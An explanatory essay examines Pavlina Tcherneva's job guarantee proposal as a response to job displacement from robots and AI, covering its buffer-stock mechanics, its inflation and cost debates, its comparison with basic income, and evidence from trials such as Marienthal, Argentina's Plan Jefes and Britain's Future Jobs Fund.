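# Pavlina Tcherneva's job guarantee as an answer to job losses from robots and AI

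## What is a job guarantee, and where does Tcherneva's version come from?

A job guarantee is a standing public offer of paid work, at a fixed minimum wage with benefits, to anyone who wants it. Economists first proposed it as a remedy for recessions and poverty. Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at Bard College in New York State and president of the Levy Economics Institute there, is a leading advocate. She also presents it as an answer to technological displacement, the loss of jobs to machines or software. Her remarks on robots and AI rest on a general theory of unemployment that she and a small group of colleagues developed in the 1990s.

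In *The Job Guarantee*, Tcherneva (2018) describes the program as "a public option for jobs". The federal government pays for the jobs, local governments and nonprofits run the projects, and the jobs are available whether the economy is strong or weak. Anyone of legal working age can take one, including part-time workers who want full-time work and people who have stopped looking for work.

Unlike workfare, Tcherneva's program would not require people to work to keep their benefits. Someone who loses a job could draw unemployment insurance first and join the program later. By contrast, William Mitchell and Martin Watts proposed in 1997 to abolish unemployment benefit once the program existed, as the British economist Malcolm Sawyer pointed out in *Employer of last resort* (2003), a thorough early critique of the idea. Tcherneva's program would also be permanent, unlike temporary public works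 such as those of the New Deal, which the US government set up as emergency measures in the 1930s. Local offices would keep planned jobs ready before anyone needs them.

### Where the idea came from

The older name for a job guarantee is "employer of last resort". The state hires people no other employer will hire, much as a central bank lends to banks that nobody else will lend to. Mitchell and Wray (2005), in *Full employment through a Job Guarantee*, use the two names interchangeably.

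Hyman Minsky, an American economist better known for his theory of financial crises, developed the idea in the 1960s while criticizing President Johnson's War on Poverty. In a passage reprinted in Multiplier Effect's *Minsky on the War on Poverty*, he wrote that preparing poor people for existing jobs could only "spread poverty more fairly". He wanted the government to create jobs as well, "taking people as they are". He argued that only the state could do this on the necessary scale, because only the state can hire everyone who turns up at a given wage. An extract from L. Randall Wray's work on Minsky, published in the Uruguayan outlet La Mañana, adds that without full employment the true minimum wage is zero, since a legal minimum does nothing for a person without a job.

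In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) still quotes Minsky's phrase for the principle: "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment". A firm hires when it expects a worker to bring in more than the worker costs. A public program can hire without that expectation, though Tcherneva insists that the work must still be useful.

In June 1998 the *Journal of Economic Issues* printed three articles that developed the proposal further. Wray's "Zero Unemployment and Stable Prices" compared the program to a buffer stock, such as those governments have run for grain, which takes in what the market does not buy and releases it when demand returns. In the passage that Sawyer quotes, Wray says the government would "buy" unemployed labor at a fixed price and "sell" it to any employer who offers more. Mitchell's "The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU" (1998) worked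 out what this would mean for inflation.

The third article, by Mathew Forstater, came closest to the subject of automation. A year earlier, Forstater (1997) had made his argument at greater length in *Selective Use of Discretionary Public Employment and Economic Flexibility*. He asked how an economy with no idle workers could adapt to change, including labor-saving inventions. He borrowed a model from the economist Adolph Lowe that divides industry into machine tools, equipment for consumer-goods factories, and consumer goods. When a new technique displaces workers, other firms need more equipment before they can employ them, and the toolmakers must first build more tools for their own use. Consumer output therefore has to fall before it can grow. Capitalist economies get through such periods because they keep people and factories idle, and Forstater thought the resulting harm to people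 unacceptable.

Forstater proposed that public employment provide the slack instead. A government can choose work that needs little equipment, such as cleaning up the environment or helping in schools. It can use labor-intensive methods where competition would force a private firm to mechanize, and it can put the jobs where the displaced workers live. *Public Employment and Economic Flexibility* (Forstater 1999) put new technologies first on the list of changes that a flexible economy must absorb. But he was writing about machinery in general, and the model assumes that new equipment will eventually give displaced workers something to do.

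By then Tcherneva had written her own model, "Mathematical Model for Full Employment and Price Stability," in June 1996, while she was still an undergraduate at Gettysburg College. She recalls wanting to show that such a program would work better than the usual ways of managing unemployment, cause less inflation, need no large deficits or constant adjustment, and tie the value of the currency to an hour of labor. Warren Mosler, an investor who arrived at the same proposal independently of Mitchell, argued in *Full Employment AND Price Stability* that the prices a government pays determine the value of its currency. By this reasoning, if Washington always pays $15 for an hour of basic work, a dollar is always worth four minutes of that work.

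In conference slides, Tcherneva (2024) described an early mathematical model, apparently this one, in which the government was the only source of demand. She later added private demand and compared three government policies: handing out income, buying investment goods, and hiring the unemployed. She has since called the buffer-stock framing useful but no longer sufficient, though she has kept the mechanism.

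### How the buffer stock works

Imagine an economy where 100 people want to work. Ordinary employers, meaning private firms and regular public agencies, hire 94 of them at an average of $30 an hour. The program hires the other 6 at a base wage of $15, which becomes the lowest wage other employers can offer. Without the program, those 6 would live on unemployment benefits worth $6 an hour. The pay figures are made up, but 6 in 100 is realistic because Tcherneva expects an established program to employ between 2 and 10 percent of the labor force.

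| | Ordinary jobs | Everyone else | Total hourly income, with the program | Total hourly income, with benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 94 | 6 | $2,910 | $2,856 |
| Slump | 88 | 12 | $2,820 | $2,712 |
| Recovery | 94 | 6 | $2,910 | $2,856 |

In the slump, ordinary employers lay off 6 people and the program hires them. Its payroll doubles from $90 to $180 an hour without anyone having to design a stimulus. Total income falls by 3.1 percent, compared with 5 percent in the economy that has only benefits. Shops and landlords lose less business, so fewer of them lay off staff. This is why Tcherneva expects private employment to swing less once the program exists.

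The wage floor stays in place throughout the slump. An employer who tries to hire at $11 finds no one willing, because all 12 people in the program already earn $15. Without the program, a person living on $6 might well accept $11 if the law allowed it.

When business recovers, a firm that needs staff offers $16 or more and hires from the pool. The program does not raise its offer to keep people, so it shrinks back to 6, and public spending falls as private spending picks up. Mitchell argued that firms would also prefer these recruits to the long-term unemployed, because people in the program keep basic work habits such as punctuality.

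Sawyer used elderly care to illustrate a practical problem with a pool of workers that doubles and halves. He argued that nobody would accept such care if it came and went with the business cycle. Mitchell and Wray replied in *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort* (2005) that much of the pool would be stable. They guessed that a US program of 8 million people might vary by about 2 million, which is much less than doubling or halving. The stable core would provide continuing services, and the rest would do work that can wait.

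Many central banks control inflation using the NAIRU, the unemployment rate below which inflation is thought to accelerate, as a guide. If the NAIRU is 6 percent and unemployment is only 4 percent, the bank raises interest rates, so firms sell less and hire less. Workers then limit their wage demands because they fear losing their jobs. Tcherneva calls the unemployed in this system a buffer stock, and she proposes replacing it with a buffer stock of employed people.

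Mitchell defined the non-accelerating inflation buffer employment ratio, or NAIBER, as the share of all employment that the program must account for to keep inflation steady. In the example, the program's share is 6 percent before the slump and 12 percent during it. When inflation rises, the authorities still raise interest rates or taxes, and people still leave ordinary jobs, but they move into a $15-an-hour job instead of unemployment. Mitchell acknowledged that this controls inflation "in much the same way as monetarism", by reducing demand, and that moving people into less productive work slows productivity growth.

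### Paying for it, and the risk of inflation

Tcherneva belongs to the school of modern monetary theory, which starts from the fact that a government like that of the United States issues the currency it spends. In Mitchell and Wray's account, such a government spends by crediting bank accounts and taxes by debiting them, so it cannot run out of dollars as a household or a city can. They say it sells bonds to help the central bank hold its interest rate and does not need the proceeds to spend. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Job Guarantee*, Tcherneva assigns the program's cost to the federal government because only it can run a budget that rises and falls with unemployment. A state or city would have to cut the program just when the most people needed it. She adds that unemployment already harms society through lost output, illness and crime.

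On this view, inflation limits public spending, and Sawyer's main objection was about inflation. He agreed that a government can always create the money. But he argued that people in the program would spend their wages, and the projects would need materials and supervisors. If unemployment were already at the NAIRU, the lowest rate at which inflation stays stable, that extra demand would push prices up.

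He also doubted that a pool of employed people would restrain wages as well as unemployment does. Mark Setterfield and colleagues put a version of this argument into a formula in 2023, which Watts and Mitchell (2026), in *The Sustainability of Full Employment under a Job Guarantee*, set out in order to dispute it:

c = (p_D + p_R) × n × (w − σ)

Here c is the cost to a worker of losing an ordinary job, p_D is the chance that the job disappears, and p_R is the chance that the employer replaces the worker with someone from outside. The time until the worker finds another ordinary job is n, the old wage is w, and the worker's income in the meantime is σ. With the figures above, w − σ is $24 an hour for someone who falls back on benefit and $15 for someone who falls back on the program. To keep c the same, the rest of the formula has to grow by 60 percent. People would have to lose their jobs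 more often or spend longer in the program, which would probably mean a bigger pool and fewer ordinary jobs.

Mitchell and Wray had answered that people in the program are a more credible threat to those in ordinary jobs than the unemployed are, because they are visibly able to work. This raises p_R, but the same advantage helps them find ordinary jobs sooner, which lowers n. Setterfield and colleagues accepted that the net effect is ambiguous. Watts and Mitchell point to Australia after the pandemic, when unemployment was at its lowest in fifty years and real wages fell. This is fair evidence that low unemployment need not set off a wage spiral. It supports Tcherneva's case less well, because she wants the program to give workers the bargaining power that those Australians lacked.

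Another worry is that the base wage will cause inflation. If the program pays more than the worst private jobs, employers must match it and will raise their prices. Mitchell and Wray call this a one-off adjustment, not inflation in the usual sense of a continuing rise. Suppose the base wage lifts the lowest wages by 25 percent, those wages make up a fifth of firms' costs, and firms pass on the whole increase. Prices rise by 5 percent and then stop, because the program keeps offering the same $15. Tcherneva relies on the same reasoning when she claims that the program stabilizes the most essential price in the economy, the wage.

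The answer depends heavily on the base wage staying at $15. If the law ties that wage to prices, the 5 percent price increase raises wages again, which adds another 1 percent to prices, then 0.2 percent, and so on, for a total of about 6.25 percent. The increases shrink only because just a fifth of costs follow the base wage. If better-paid workers insisted on preserving the gap between their pay and the base wage, a larger share of costs would follow it, and as that share approached 100 percent, one raise would set off a wage-price spiral. Mitchell and Wray conceded that a program with an indexed wage could need a larger pool than the NAIRU does, but said they were not proposing one. Sawyer had already argued that if a fixed dollar amount is what steadies prices, a government could get the same effect by freezing unemployment benefit or the minimum wage.

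A fixed wage also stops being a living wage as prices rise. At 3 percent inflation, $15 buys after ten years what $11.16 buys today. Wray accepted in 1998 that the government would have to raise the base wage from time to time, and compared each raise to devaluing a currency to reflect inflation from other causes. Tcherneva raised her proposed wage from $15 in 2018 to $20 in 2026, an increase of a third. An occasional raise of that size could push prices up just once, but a raise that workers and firms expect every year would work much like indexing the wage to prices.

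## What does she say about robots and AI, and why does she prefer jobs to cash?

In her 2018 answers to common questions about the job guarantee, Tcherneva writes that automation will replace many jobs and arguably should. She adds that new technology creates a need for new work, and that most jobs of the future do not exist yet. But she expects involuntary unemployment, in which people want paid work and cannot find it, to continue whatever happens to technology, so her case for the program does not depend on a forecast about robots.

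She also denies that any "iron law of technology" decides which jobs machines do. People still pay extra for in-person teaching, she says, although countless university courses are online, and nobody can provide hospice care through a television set. Her last point is that "robots cannot vote". Societies choose which technologies to adopt, and "no robot can stand in the way" if voters want a job for everyone who seeks one.

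This is a good argument about public jobs, because a city can pay people to look after a park even if a machine would do it more cheaply. It helps less with private jobs. Tcherneva's program would offer different work to insurance claims staff who were replaced by software, but it would not stop the company from replacing them.

According to Anupama Kumar's review for the London School of Economics, Tcherneva argues in her 2020 book, *The Case for a Job Guarantee*, that most jobs today are in services such as care and education, where machines cannot easily replace people. Tcherneva's program would also offer these jobs. But she wrote both texts before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the technologies she had in mind in 2018 were online courses, apps and electronic whiteboards.

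### Her remarks on AI

Tcherneva's recent papers briefly name three harms from AI. Near the end of her April 2026 paper, she lists pressures on working families, including "AI displacing entire sectors" and making jobs more precarious, meaning worse paid, less stable or less protected. She does not say which sectors, how many jobs or how soon.

She writes more about AI making services worse. Tcherneva (2025), in *The Death of the Social Contract and the Enshittification of Jobs*, borrows the word "enshittification" from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses it for the way online platforms get worse as their owners pursue profit. One paragraph applies it to AI. She says electricity companies use AI forecasts to justify higher charges at peak times, large landlords use AI to issue fees and file evictions, and healthcare companies use it to judge claims and steer doctors toward cheaper treatment.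 Chatbots replace customer support staff and often send people through endless scripts. She cites no studies for these examples. Customer support is the closest she comes to naming an occupation that AI is taking over.

In two sentences on the AI investment boom in the same paper, she notes that many people think it is a bubble and warns that it could end in a crisis worse than that of 2008. House Democrats who share this worry proposed a resolution in October 2026 against rescuing companies if the bubble bursts and in favor of protecting workers, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026).

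Tcherneva does not explain how a job guarantee would address each of these harms, but her general case suggests some answers. The program is best suited to a crash, because a buffer stock works best when ordinary employers eventually hire again. It also offers some protection against worse jobs, because people could quit them for the program. It would not stop a landlord from automating evictions, although her plans for public housing and clinics might give people an alternative. The hardest case is when entire sectors disappear, because the old employers would never hire again. The 2025 paper describes the program as a bridge from declining industries to emerging ones, but does not mention AI at that point.

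Tcherneva seems to have written little else on the subject. In July 2026, none of the articles and media appearances listed on her website had a title about AI.

### Her case against a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test. Tcherneva has argued against it since long before the current AI boom. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Many people without work want a job, and a cash payment does not create one.
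2. Most of the harm of unemployment comes from losing the job itself, and only a small part from losing the income.
3. Families also need care, housing and public services, and cash does not produce them.
4. A basic income adds to spending in booms as well as slumps, so it causes inflation without stabilizing employment.
5. A government should therefore offer jobs, which provide an income as well.

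In the 2021 interview *Guaranteeing the Right to Decent Work* (Tcherneva, Belaich and Lojkine), Tcherneva says that under a basic income there would still be too few jobs, and people would have to compete for them. Her opponents can reply that recipients spend their money, which creates jobs, and that some people would choose to work less, which leaves more jobs for others. Both effects are plausible, but neither guarantees that a particular person will find work.

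Guy Standing, a British economist and well-known advocate of basic income, rejects the premise that people need jobs in particular. He distinguishes work, which includes raising children and caring for parents, from a job, which means working under someone else's direction. A basic income would let people do the work they value and refuse bad jobs. Tcherneva also wants people to be able to refuse bad jobs, but she argues that employers would have to match the pay and conditions of a public job, whereas a basic income sets no such standard.

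She cites a 1995 paper by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann for the claim that most of the harm from unemployment is not lost income. She says they found that 85 to 93 percent of the harm is non-financial. The Winkelmanns used a survey that asked the same German men every year in the 1980s how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared each man's answers over time, so that a naturally gloomy person who was often out of work would not distort the result. They then estimated how satisfaction changed with income, and how far it fell when a man lost his job but his income stayed the same.

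Estimates of how much of the harm from losing a job is non-financial depend heavily on measuring the effect of income correctly. In an invented example, losing a job lowers a man's satisfaction by 1 point, and the usual effect of income accounts for only 0.1 of that, so 90 percent of the harm counts as non-financial. If the true effect of income were three times as large, that share would fall to 70 percent. Income can look less important than it is because people often misreport it, and because a single year's change may matter less to them than a lasting one. German unemployment benefits also replaced roughly two-thirds of take-home pay at the time, far more than most Americans get. Tcherneva is probably right that most of the harm was not financial, but the exact percentages do not carry over to the United States.

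Some of that harm may come from feeling that one ought to be working. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job showed no such gain. This is the best evidence for the basic income side, because it suggests that a change of status can remove part of the harm without giving anyone a job. If AI put a large share of the population out of work, being jobless might become less shameful, but the study doesn't show whether it would be any less lonely or aimless.

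On care and housing, Tcherneva argues that a family can have enough money and still find no childcare place. The usual reply is that people with money to spend attract suppliers. This is more convincing for meals than for housing in a crowded city, where extra cash may mostly raise rents. Many supporters of a basic income also want public services, and Standing points out that cash would help people who already provide unpaid care at home. Tcherneva makes a stronger, political objection in the 2021 interview, where she calls a basic income the quickest way to get rid of existing safety nets. Whether it would do that depends on who designs it, and a job guarantee carries the same risk, since Mitchell and Watts wanted theirs to replace unemployment benefit.

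Tcherneva makes her macroeconomic objections to a basic income in a 2012 reply to Standing and in earlier work. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost some $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output, whether the economy was in a boom or a slump. Spending on a job guarantee would rise in a slump and fall in a boom. She also argues that a basic income adds to spending without adding to output, and may reduce output if people leave their jobs. Prices would then rise, the payment would buy less, and the government would face pressure to increase it.

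Standing answers each of these points. The government can tax back much of the money from people who do not need it, so total spending need not rise by $3.1 trillion. He has also proposed adding an amount that grows in recessions, which would make the payment work more like Tcherneva's program. And in basic income trials that he helped run in Indian villages, people worked more, partly because they could afford to invest in their own farms. That result may not apply to a rich country where few people lack money for seeds or a sewing machine.

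A job guarantee also adds to spending, as Sawyer objected. In the 2021 interview, Tcherneva says that in the Levy Institute's model, the US program raised inflation by at most 0.74 percentage points, and soon by only 0.09. People in the program would mostly produce free services such as cleaner parks, which would do little to hold down grocery prices and rents. The main advantage of her program over Standing's is that it is much smaller and adjusts to the business cycle.

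Tcherneva has recently become less hostile to basic income. Her 2026 paper lists it with unemployment insurance and job guarantees among policies that cannot end precarious work by themselves but could as part of a wider set of reforms.

### Does work give people something that cash cannot?

The most direct test of a job guarantee in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes the former factory settlement of Marienthal. In the 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal after its textile mill closed, and described how people without work lost their sense of time and withdrew from public life. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year or more. People could refuse without losing their benefits. Those who accepted prepared for about two months, then took subsidized jobs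 or worked for a new social enterprise. They were paid at least the wage agreed between unions and employers.

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023). They sorted 62 people into similar pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start first. In February 2021, before the second group started, the first group had higher incomes and felt more financially secure than the second. Its members also had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued. Their physical health had not changed. Kasy and Lehner found similar effects when they compared participants with unemployed people in other towns, and long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl fell sharply.

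This is good evidence that a guaranteed job is better than waiting on unemployment benefit. It does not show that a job is better than cash, because the people who got jobs also got more money. The randomized comparison lasted only about four months, during a winter of pandemic lockdowns, when staying at home may have been unusually lonely. The participants had also been out of work for a long time, and someone who lost a well-paid office job to AI last month might be less satisfied with a job at the lowest agreed wage.

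Tcherneva's own evidence on jobs and cash comes from Argentina, where the government created a public jobs program, Plan Jefes, during the crisis of the early 2000s. Most participants were poor women. The government later moved many of them to a program that paid cash without requiring work. In *What Do Poor Women Want?* (2012), Tcherneva used surveys and her fieldwork to show that the women overwhelmingly wanted paid work.

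The women's answers deserve some weight because they had done the work and knew what they would be giving up. But they had also chosen to join, so women who preferred to stay at home were less likely to be asked. Tcherneva was not neutral, since Argentina based the program on a model she and her colleagues had devised. A public job was also a first step into paid work for many of the women, whereas it would be a step down for a laid-off accountant.

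The largest recent American cash trial, partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, covered Texas and Illinois. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the people who got $1,000 worked a little over an hour less per week, and that their participation in the labor market was 2 percentage points lower. The recipients used most of the extra time for leisure, and their jobs did not get better. In a companion paper on health, the same team found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

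These results give Tcherneva some support. Supporters of a basic income hope it will let people hold out for better jobs, and in this trial it did not. But the trial could not show what would happen if everyone received the money, because employers had no reason to improve jobs across a whole city for a few recipients. The recipients were also not people whose occupation had disappeared. Most could still find work if they wanted it, and $12,000 a year would replace only part of a typical salary. The effect on mental health faded, so the effects measured in Marienthal might also fade, since the random comparison there ended long before a year had passed.

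In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the value of work from the value of pay. In a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, they gave some people a job and others the same money without work. Those with jobs gained much more in mental well-being than those who got only cash, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. This is the clearest support for Tcherneva's claim that work gives people something cash cannot. But the refugees lived in a camp where they had little else to do. An American who lost a job to automation and received $1,000 a month could study, volunteer or look after relatives, so the advantage of a job over cash would probably be smaller.

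### The debate in 2026

Advocates of cash have lately turned from a basic income to an "AI dividend", which would pay every citizen a share of the profits from AI. Some plans copy the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly sum. Others would give people stock in companies instead of cash.

Gene Sperling opposes making such payments the main response to job losses. He advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy. In January 2026 he started a policy center to work on disruption from AI, according to Axios' *Gene Sperling unveils Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown* (2026). In *On AI*, an essay of November 20, Sperling (2026) argues that the goal should be full employment. He agrees that the public should share in any large gains from AI. But he thinks relying on equal payments to everyone undervalues the purpose and social contact that people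 get from work, overlooks how full employment raises wages and gives workers power, and passes up the chance to create jobs in areas such as care.

Tcherneva makes similar points about work, bargaining power and care. Sperling adds that huge universal payments would probably crowd out spending on new jobs. This seems to conflict with Tcherneva's view that the federal government cannot run out of dollars, but she could reply that inflation limits how much it can spend on both. Full employment is also a broader goal than a job guarantee. For example, a government could pay for a million new care jobs without promising work to everyone who asks.

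Sperling's main historical example is the New Deal. In 1933, when nearly a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would be much cheaper than running work programs. Roosevelt chose the programs because he wanted to preserve people's self-respect as well as feed them. Sperling also cites research showing that young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed them on public land, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. That is encouraging for young people who cannot find a first job, but it is weaker evidence about a 50-year-old whose skills have lost their value.

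Bruenig (2026) takes the opposite side in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, arguing that the welfare state can already handle any amount of unemployment from AI. His editor points out in the introduction that most Americans do not have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. Countries know how to support them with benefits, education and healthcare, and more productive technology makes this easier to afford. This is a strong answer on income, but it does less for the people Tcherneva has in mind, who want to work and cannot.

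The argument may matter less than both sides expect. Sperling gives the unemployment rate as a low 4.1 percent, although 70 percent of Americans fear that AI will reduce job opportunities. The economist Dean Baker doubts that AI will cause large job losses. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026), he notes that American output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment, and that strong unions helped to turn the growth into higher wages. Tcherneva (2025) also credits unions, but argues that they were strong because heavy government spending during and after World War II kept unemployment low.

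Members of Congress have proposed both jobs and cash. In September, Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts again put forward a resolution for a federal job guarantee (Pressley, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). A month later, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). A year of benefits would support many people through a recession, but someone whose occupation had disappeared might need to find a new one before the benefits ended.

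## How would the program employ and retrain a worker replaced by a machine?

Tcherneva's 2018 blueprint explains how a job guarantee would run. Suppose an insurance company replaces Dana, a call-center agent who earns $18 an hour, with a chatbot. Dana and her circumstances are invented, but the program's offices, choices and rules come from Tcherneva and her co-authors, except where noted.

### From layoff to public job

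Dana would start at the local unemployment office. Many of these offices are already called American Job Centers, and they help people claim benefits, write resumes and finish high school. Tcherneva thinks they achieve little because there are too few jobs to send people to, so training mostly ends up "shifting people along the unemployment line". She would have the offices offer jobs as well.

Staff would first look for an ordinary job for Dana. If they found none, she could take either unemployment benefit or a public job, but not both at once. For example, if the benefit were half her old pay, she would get $360 a week and have her days free to look for work. The public job would pay $600 for a 40-hour week and provide health insurance and childcare.

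The job would come from a Community Jobs Bank, a list of projects that each town prepares in advance. Town officials and community groups would survey what the area needs, and the federal Department of Labor would set guidelines for what counts as useful work. Tcherneva models the bank on the US government's emergency stockpile of medicines. If no suitable project was ready, the worker could assist a librarian, teacher or nurse until one was.

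A town or a nonprofit would be Dana's legal employer, and the Department of Labor would pay her wage. Tcherneva gives a practical reason for this arrangement. Congress would have to pass a new law before the program could hire millions of people as federal employees. Wray, Dantas and colleagues (2018) add a political reason in *Public Service Employment*, a report that Tcherneva co-wrote. The federal government directly employed only 2.8 million people, and the program might need five times as many. They also exclude for-profit firms, including Dana's old company, because such firms might replace their own staff with workers the government pays for.

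In one of Tcherneva's examples, a city clears its vacant lots, and people with basic computer skills keep the records and handle logistics. Dana could do that work. As a hypothetical second job, she could phone elderly people who live alone and arrange their meals and transport.

Dana's supervisors could dismiss her for not turning up or for endangering others, but only after trying to help her or find her a more suitable job. She could stay in the program permanently or leave whenever another employer offered something better. If the town decided her work was essential, it could make the job a regular public post at higher pay.

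The blueprint is weakest on how Dana would find a new occupation. Tcherneva argues that it makes no difference to unemployed people whether a recession or a lasting change in the economy cost them their jobs. They need income either way, but the cause affects what training they need. Someone waiting for a factory to reopen can spend six months repairing trails, while Dana needs to learn a skill that employers will still pay for in ten years. Tcherneva promises extra training, apprenticeships and job placement help for people who have trouble leaving the program, but she does not say how long the training would last or who would certify it.

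### What kinds of work?

Tcherneva proposed running the program as a "National Care Act" with three kinds of work:

- **Care for the environment:** planting trees, controlling floods, removing invasive species, monitoring fish and insulating homes.
- **Care for the community:** cleaning up vacant properties, building playgrounds, restoring historical sites, and running tool libraries and community theaters.
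- **Care for people:** looking after the elderly, running after-school activities, and helping veterans, new mothers and former prisoners.

Tcherneva's example of a former coal town shows how the program might work where a whole industry has disappeared. Former miners build channels that carry river water into the abandoned mines, turning them into lakes. Other residents replant forests and start community gardens, and the town surveys water quality and malnutrition. The plan uses some of the miners' old skills, but it does not cover what private work would follow once the lakes were full.

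Tcherneva did not want to rely on large infrastructure projects. A city cannot easily speed up work on a bridge in a recession and abandon it halfway when the economy recovers. Construction jobs also tend to need specialized skills and go mostly to men, and many unemployed people live in places that do not need large projects such as levees. Wray and colleagues add that the Davis-Bacon Act requires federal construction projects to pay the local going rate, which is often more than $15 an hour. They would therefore limit participants mostly to small jobs, such as installing playground equipment.

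By November 2025 Tcherneva was emphasizing training more. She wants the program to be a "continuous training hub" that helps people leave declining industries and prepares them for care work, solar installation and making buildings more energy-efficient. She also wants workers to be able to take their skills elsewhere, whereas some private employers make people repay thousands of dollars in training costs if they quit, which can trap them in bad jobs.

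Retraining is a sensible aim, but a training hub needs employers who will hire the people it trains. Wray and colleagues warned against training people for jobs that do not exist. Much of the demand for care comes from people who cannot pay for it, so many of the new care jobs would exist only if the government funded them.

### How much would it cost?

At $15 an hour, a full-time participant would earn $31,200 a year. Benefits worth 20 percent of wages would raise the cost per worker to $37,440, and another 25 percent for materials and administration would raise it to $46,800. Tcherneva estimated that 11 to 16 million people would have joined in early 2018. She estimated the program's direct cost at 1.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP and its net cost at 0.8 to 2 percent.

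These figures do not seem to fit together. Fifteen million people at $46,800 each would cost $702 billion, or about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2019. The simulation behind her estimate, which Wray and colleagues describe, puts the average direct cost of a program of about that size at only $543 billion a year. Most of the difference comes from working hours:

| | Full-time worker | Average worker in the simulation |
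|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 40 | 32 |
| Wages per year | $31,200 | $24,960 |
| Benefits | $6,240 | $4,992 |
| Materials and administration | $9,360 | $6,240 |
| Total per person | $46,800 | $36,192 |
| Total for 15 million people | $702 billion | $543 billion |

The shorter week accounts for about 85 percent of the gap. The rest arises because the simulation sets materials at 25 percent of wages, excluding benefits. The simulation also keeps the wage at $15 until 2027 while GDP grows by about 4 percent a year, so the direct cost of the larger version falls from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2019 to 1.7 percent in 2027.

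An average of 32 hours a week is plausible for a program that attracts many students and parents. But AI layoffs would probably bring in more people like Dana, who are used to full-time work and need full-time pay. Each would cost 25 percent more than the simulation's average participant.

The net cost is lower than the direct cost because participants would pay taxes and claim less from other programs. In the larger version, the government would save about $19 billion a year on Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, and another $19 billion on a tax credit for low earners. Together, these savings make up about $38 billion of the roughly $200 billion total reduction. Much of the rest depends on the model's forecast that the program's spending would stimulate the economy and create up to 4.2 million private jobs. That forecast is less convincing if companies respond to higher sales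 by buying more software instead of hiring.

### What would it pay today?

Tcherneva mentioned a wage of $20 an hour in April 2026, which comes to $41,600 a year. She also wrote that wages would follow "prevailing rates where applicable", whereas the 2018 plan paid everyone the same. Every job would come with Medicare (the public health insurance that now mainly covers older people), Social Security, free public childcare and two weeks of paid leave that grows with experience.

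Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution calls for locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). That would be $52,000 a year, a quarter more than Tcherneva's figure. Pressley also links a job guarantee to AI more directly than Tcherneva does. In a post that appears on Votewiser's *Ayanna Pressley MA Democratic Representative*, she calls the threat of AI job displacement "real" and presents the resolution as a solution.

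At the higher wage of $25 an hour, many people who already have jobs might want to join the program, since almost half of American workers earn less than that, according to Tcherneva's 2025 paper. Wray and colleagues expected only about 160,000 full-time workers to leave low-wage jobs for the program at $15, so their estimates of its size are of little use for a program that pays $25.

The resolution would not create jobs by itself, because a House resolution of this kind does not become law. Pressley (2024) based an earlier version, *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government to create a Federal job*, on the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

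### What happened when governments tried it?

Argentina's Plan Jefes supports Tcherneva's claim that governments can hire quickly. It was running within six months of becoming law and grew to 2 million people, or 13 percent of the labor force. It gave unemployed heads of household four hours of work a day on projects such as soup kitchens and repairs. The economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found in 2004 that it reduced unemployment, but that about half of the participants would otherwise have been outside the labor force. A universal program would also be open to these people, so it would probably attract many more applicants than there are layoffs.

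It is harder to show that public jobs lead to other work. Plan Jefes shrank as the economy recovered, but the government also moved many women from the program to cash payments, so we can't tell from the decline how many participants found jobs.

Britain's Future Jobs Fund offers better evidence. From 2009 it paid charities and local councils to hire unemployed people, mostly aged 18 to 24, for about six months. Tcherneva reports that 43 percent moved into permanent jobs within a year, but some would have found work anyway. In 2012 the British government compared participants with similar young people who had not taken part, and found that participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidized job two years after starting. By the time of the comparison, a new government had closed the program.

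From 1978 to 1980, the United States tried a job guarantee for teenagers from poor families. It employed 76,000 of them, and Tcherneva credits it with narrowing the employment gap between black and white teenagers. She does not mention that participants had to stay in school or return to it. George Farkas and colleagues, who compared the trial areas with similar places, found that black participants still earned more some months after the trial ended. But the trial did not lead more teenagers to finish high school.

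These two programs may have done unusually well. In 2018 David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined the results of more than 200 evaluations of employment programs around the world. On average, public jobs did little or nothing to improve people's later chances of finding ordinary work. Training helped more, but the benefits usually took two years or more to appear. Tcherneva would reply that a public job is worth having even if it doesn't lead to another job. That is fair, but it weakens her description of the program as a bridge to new industries.

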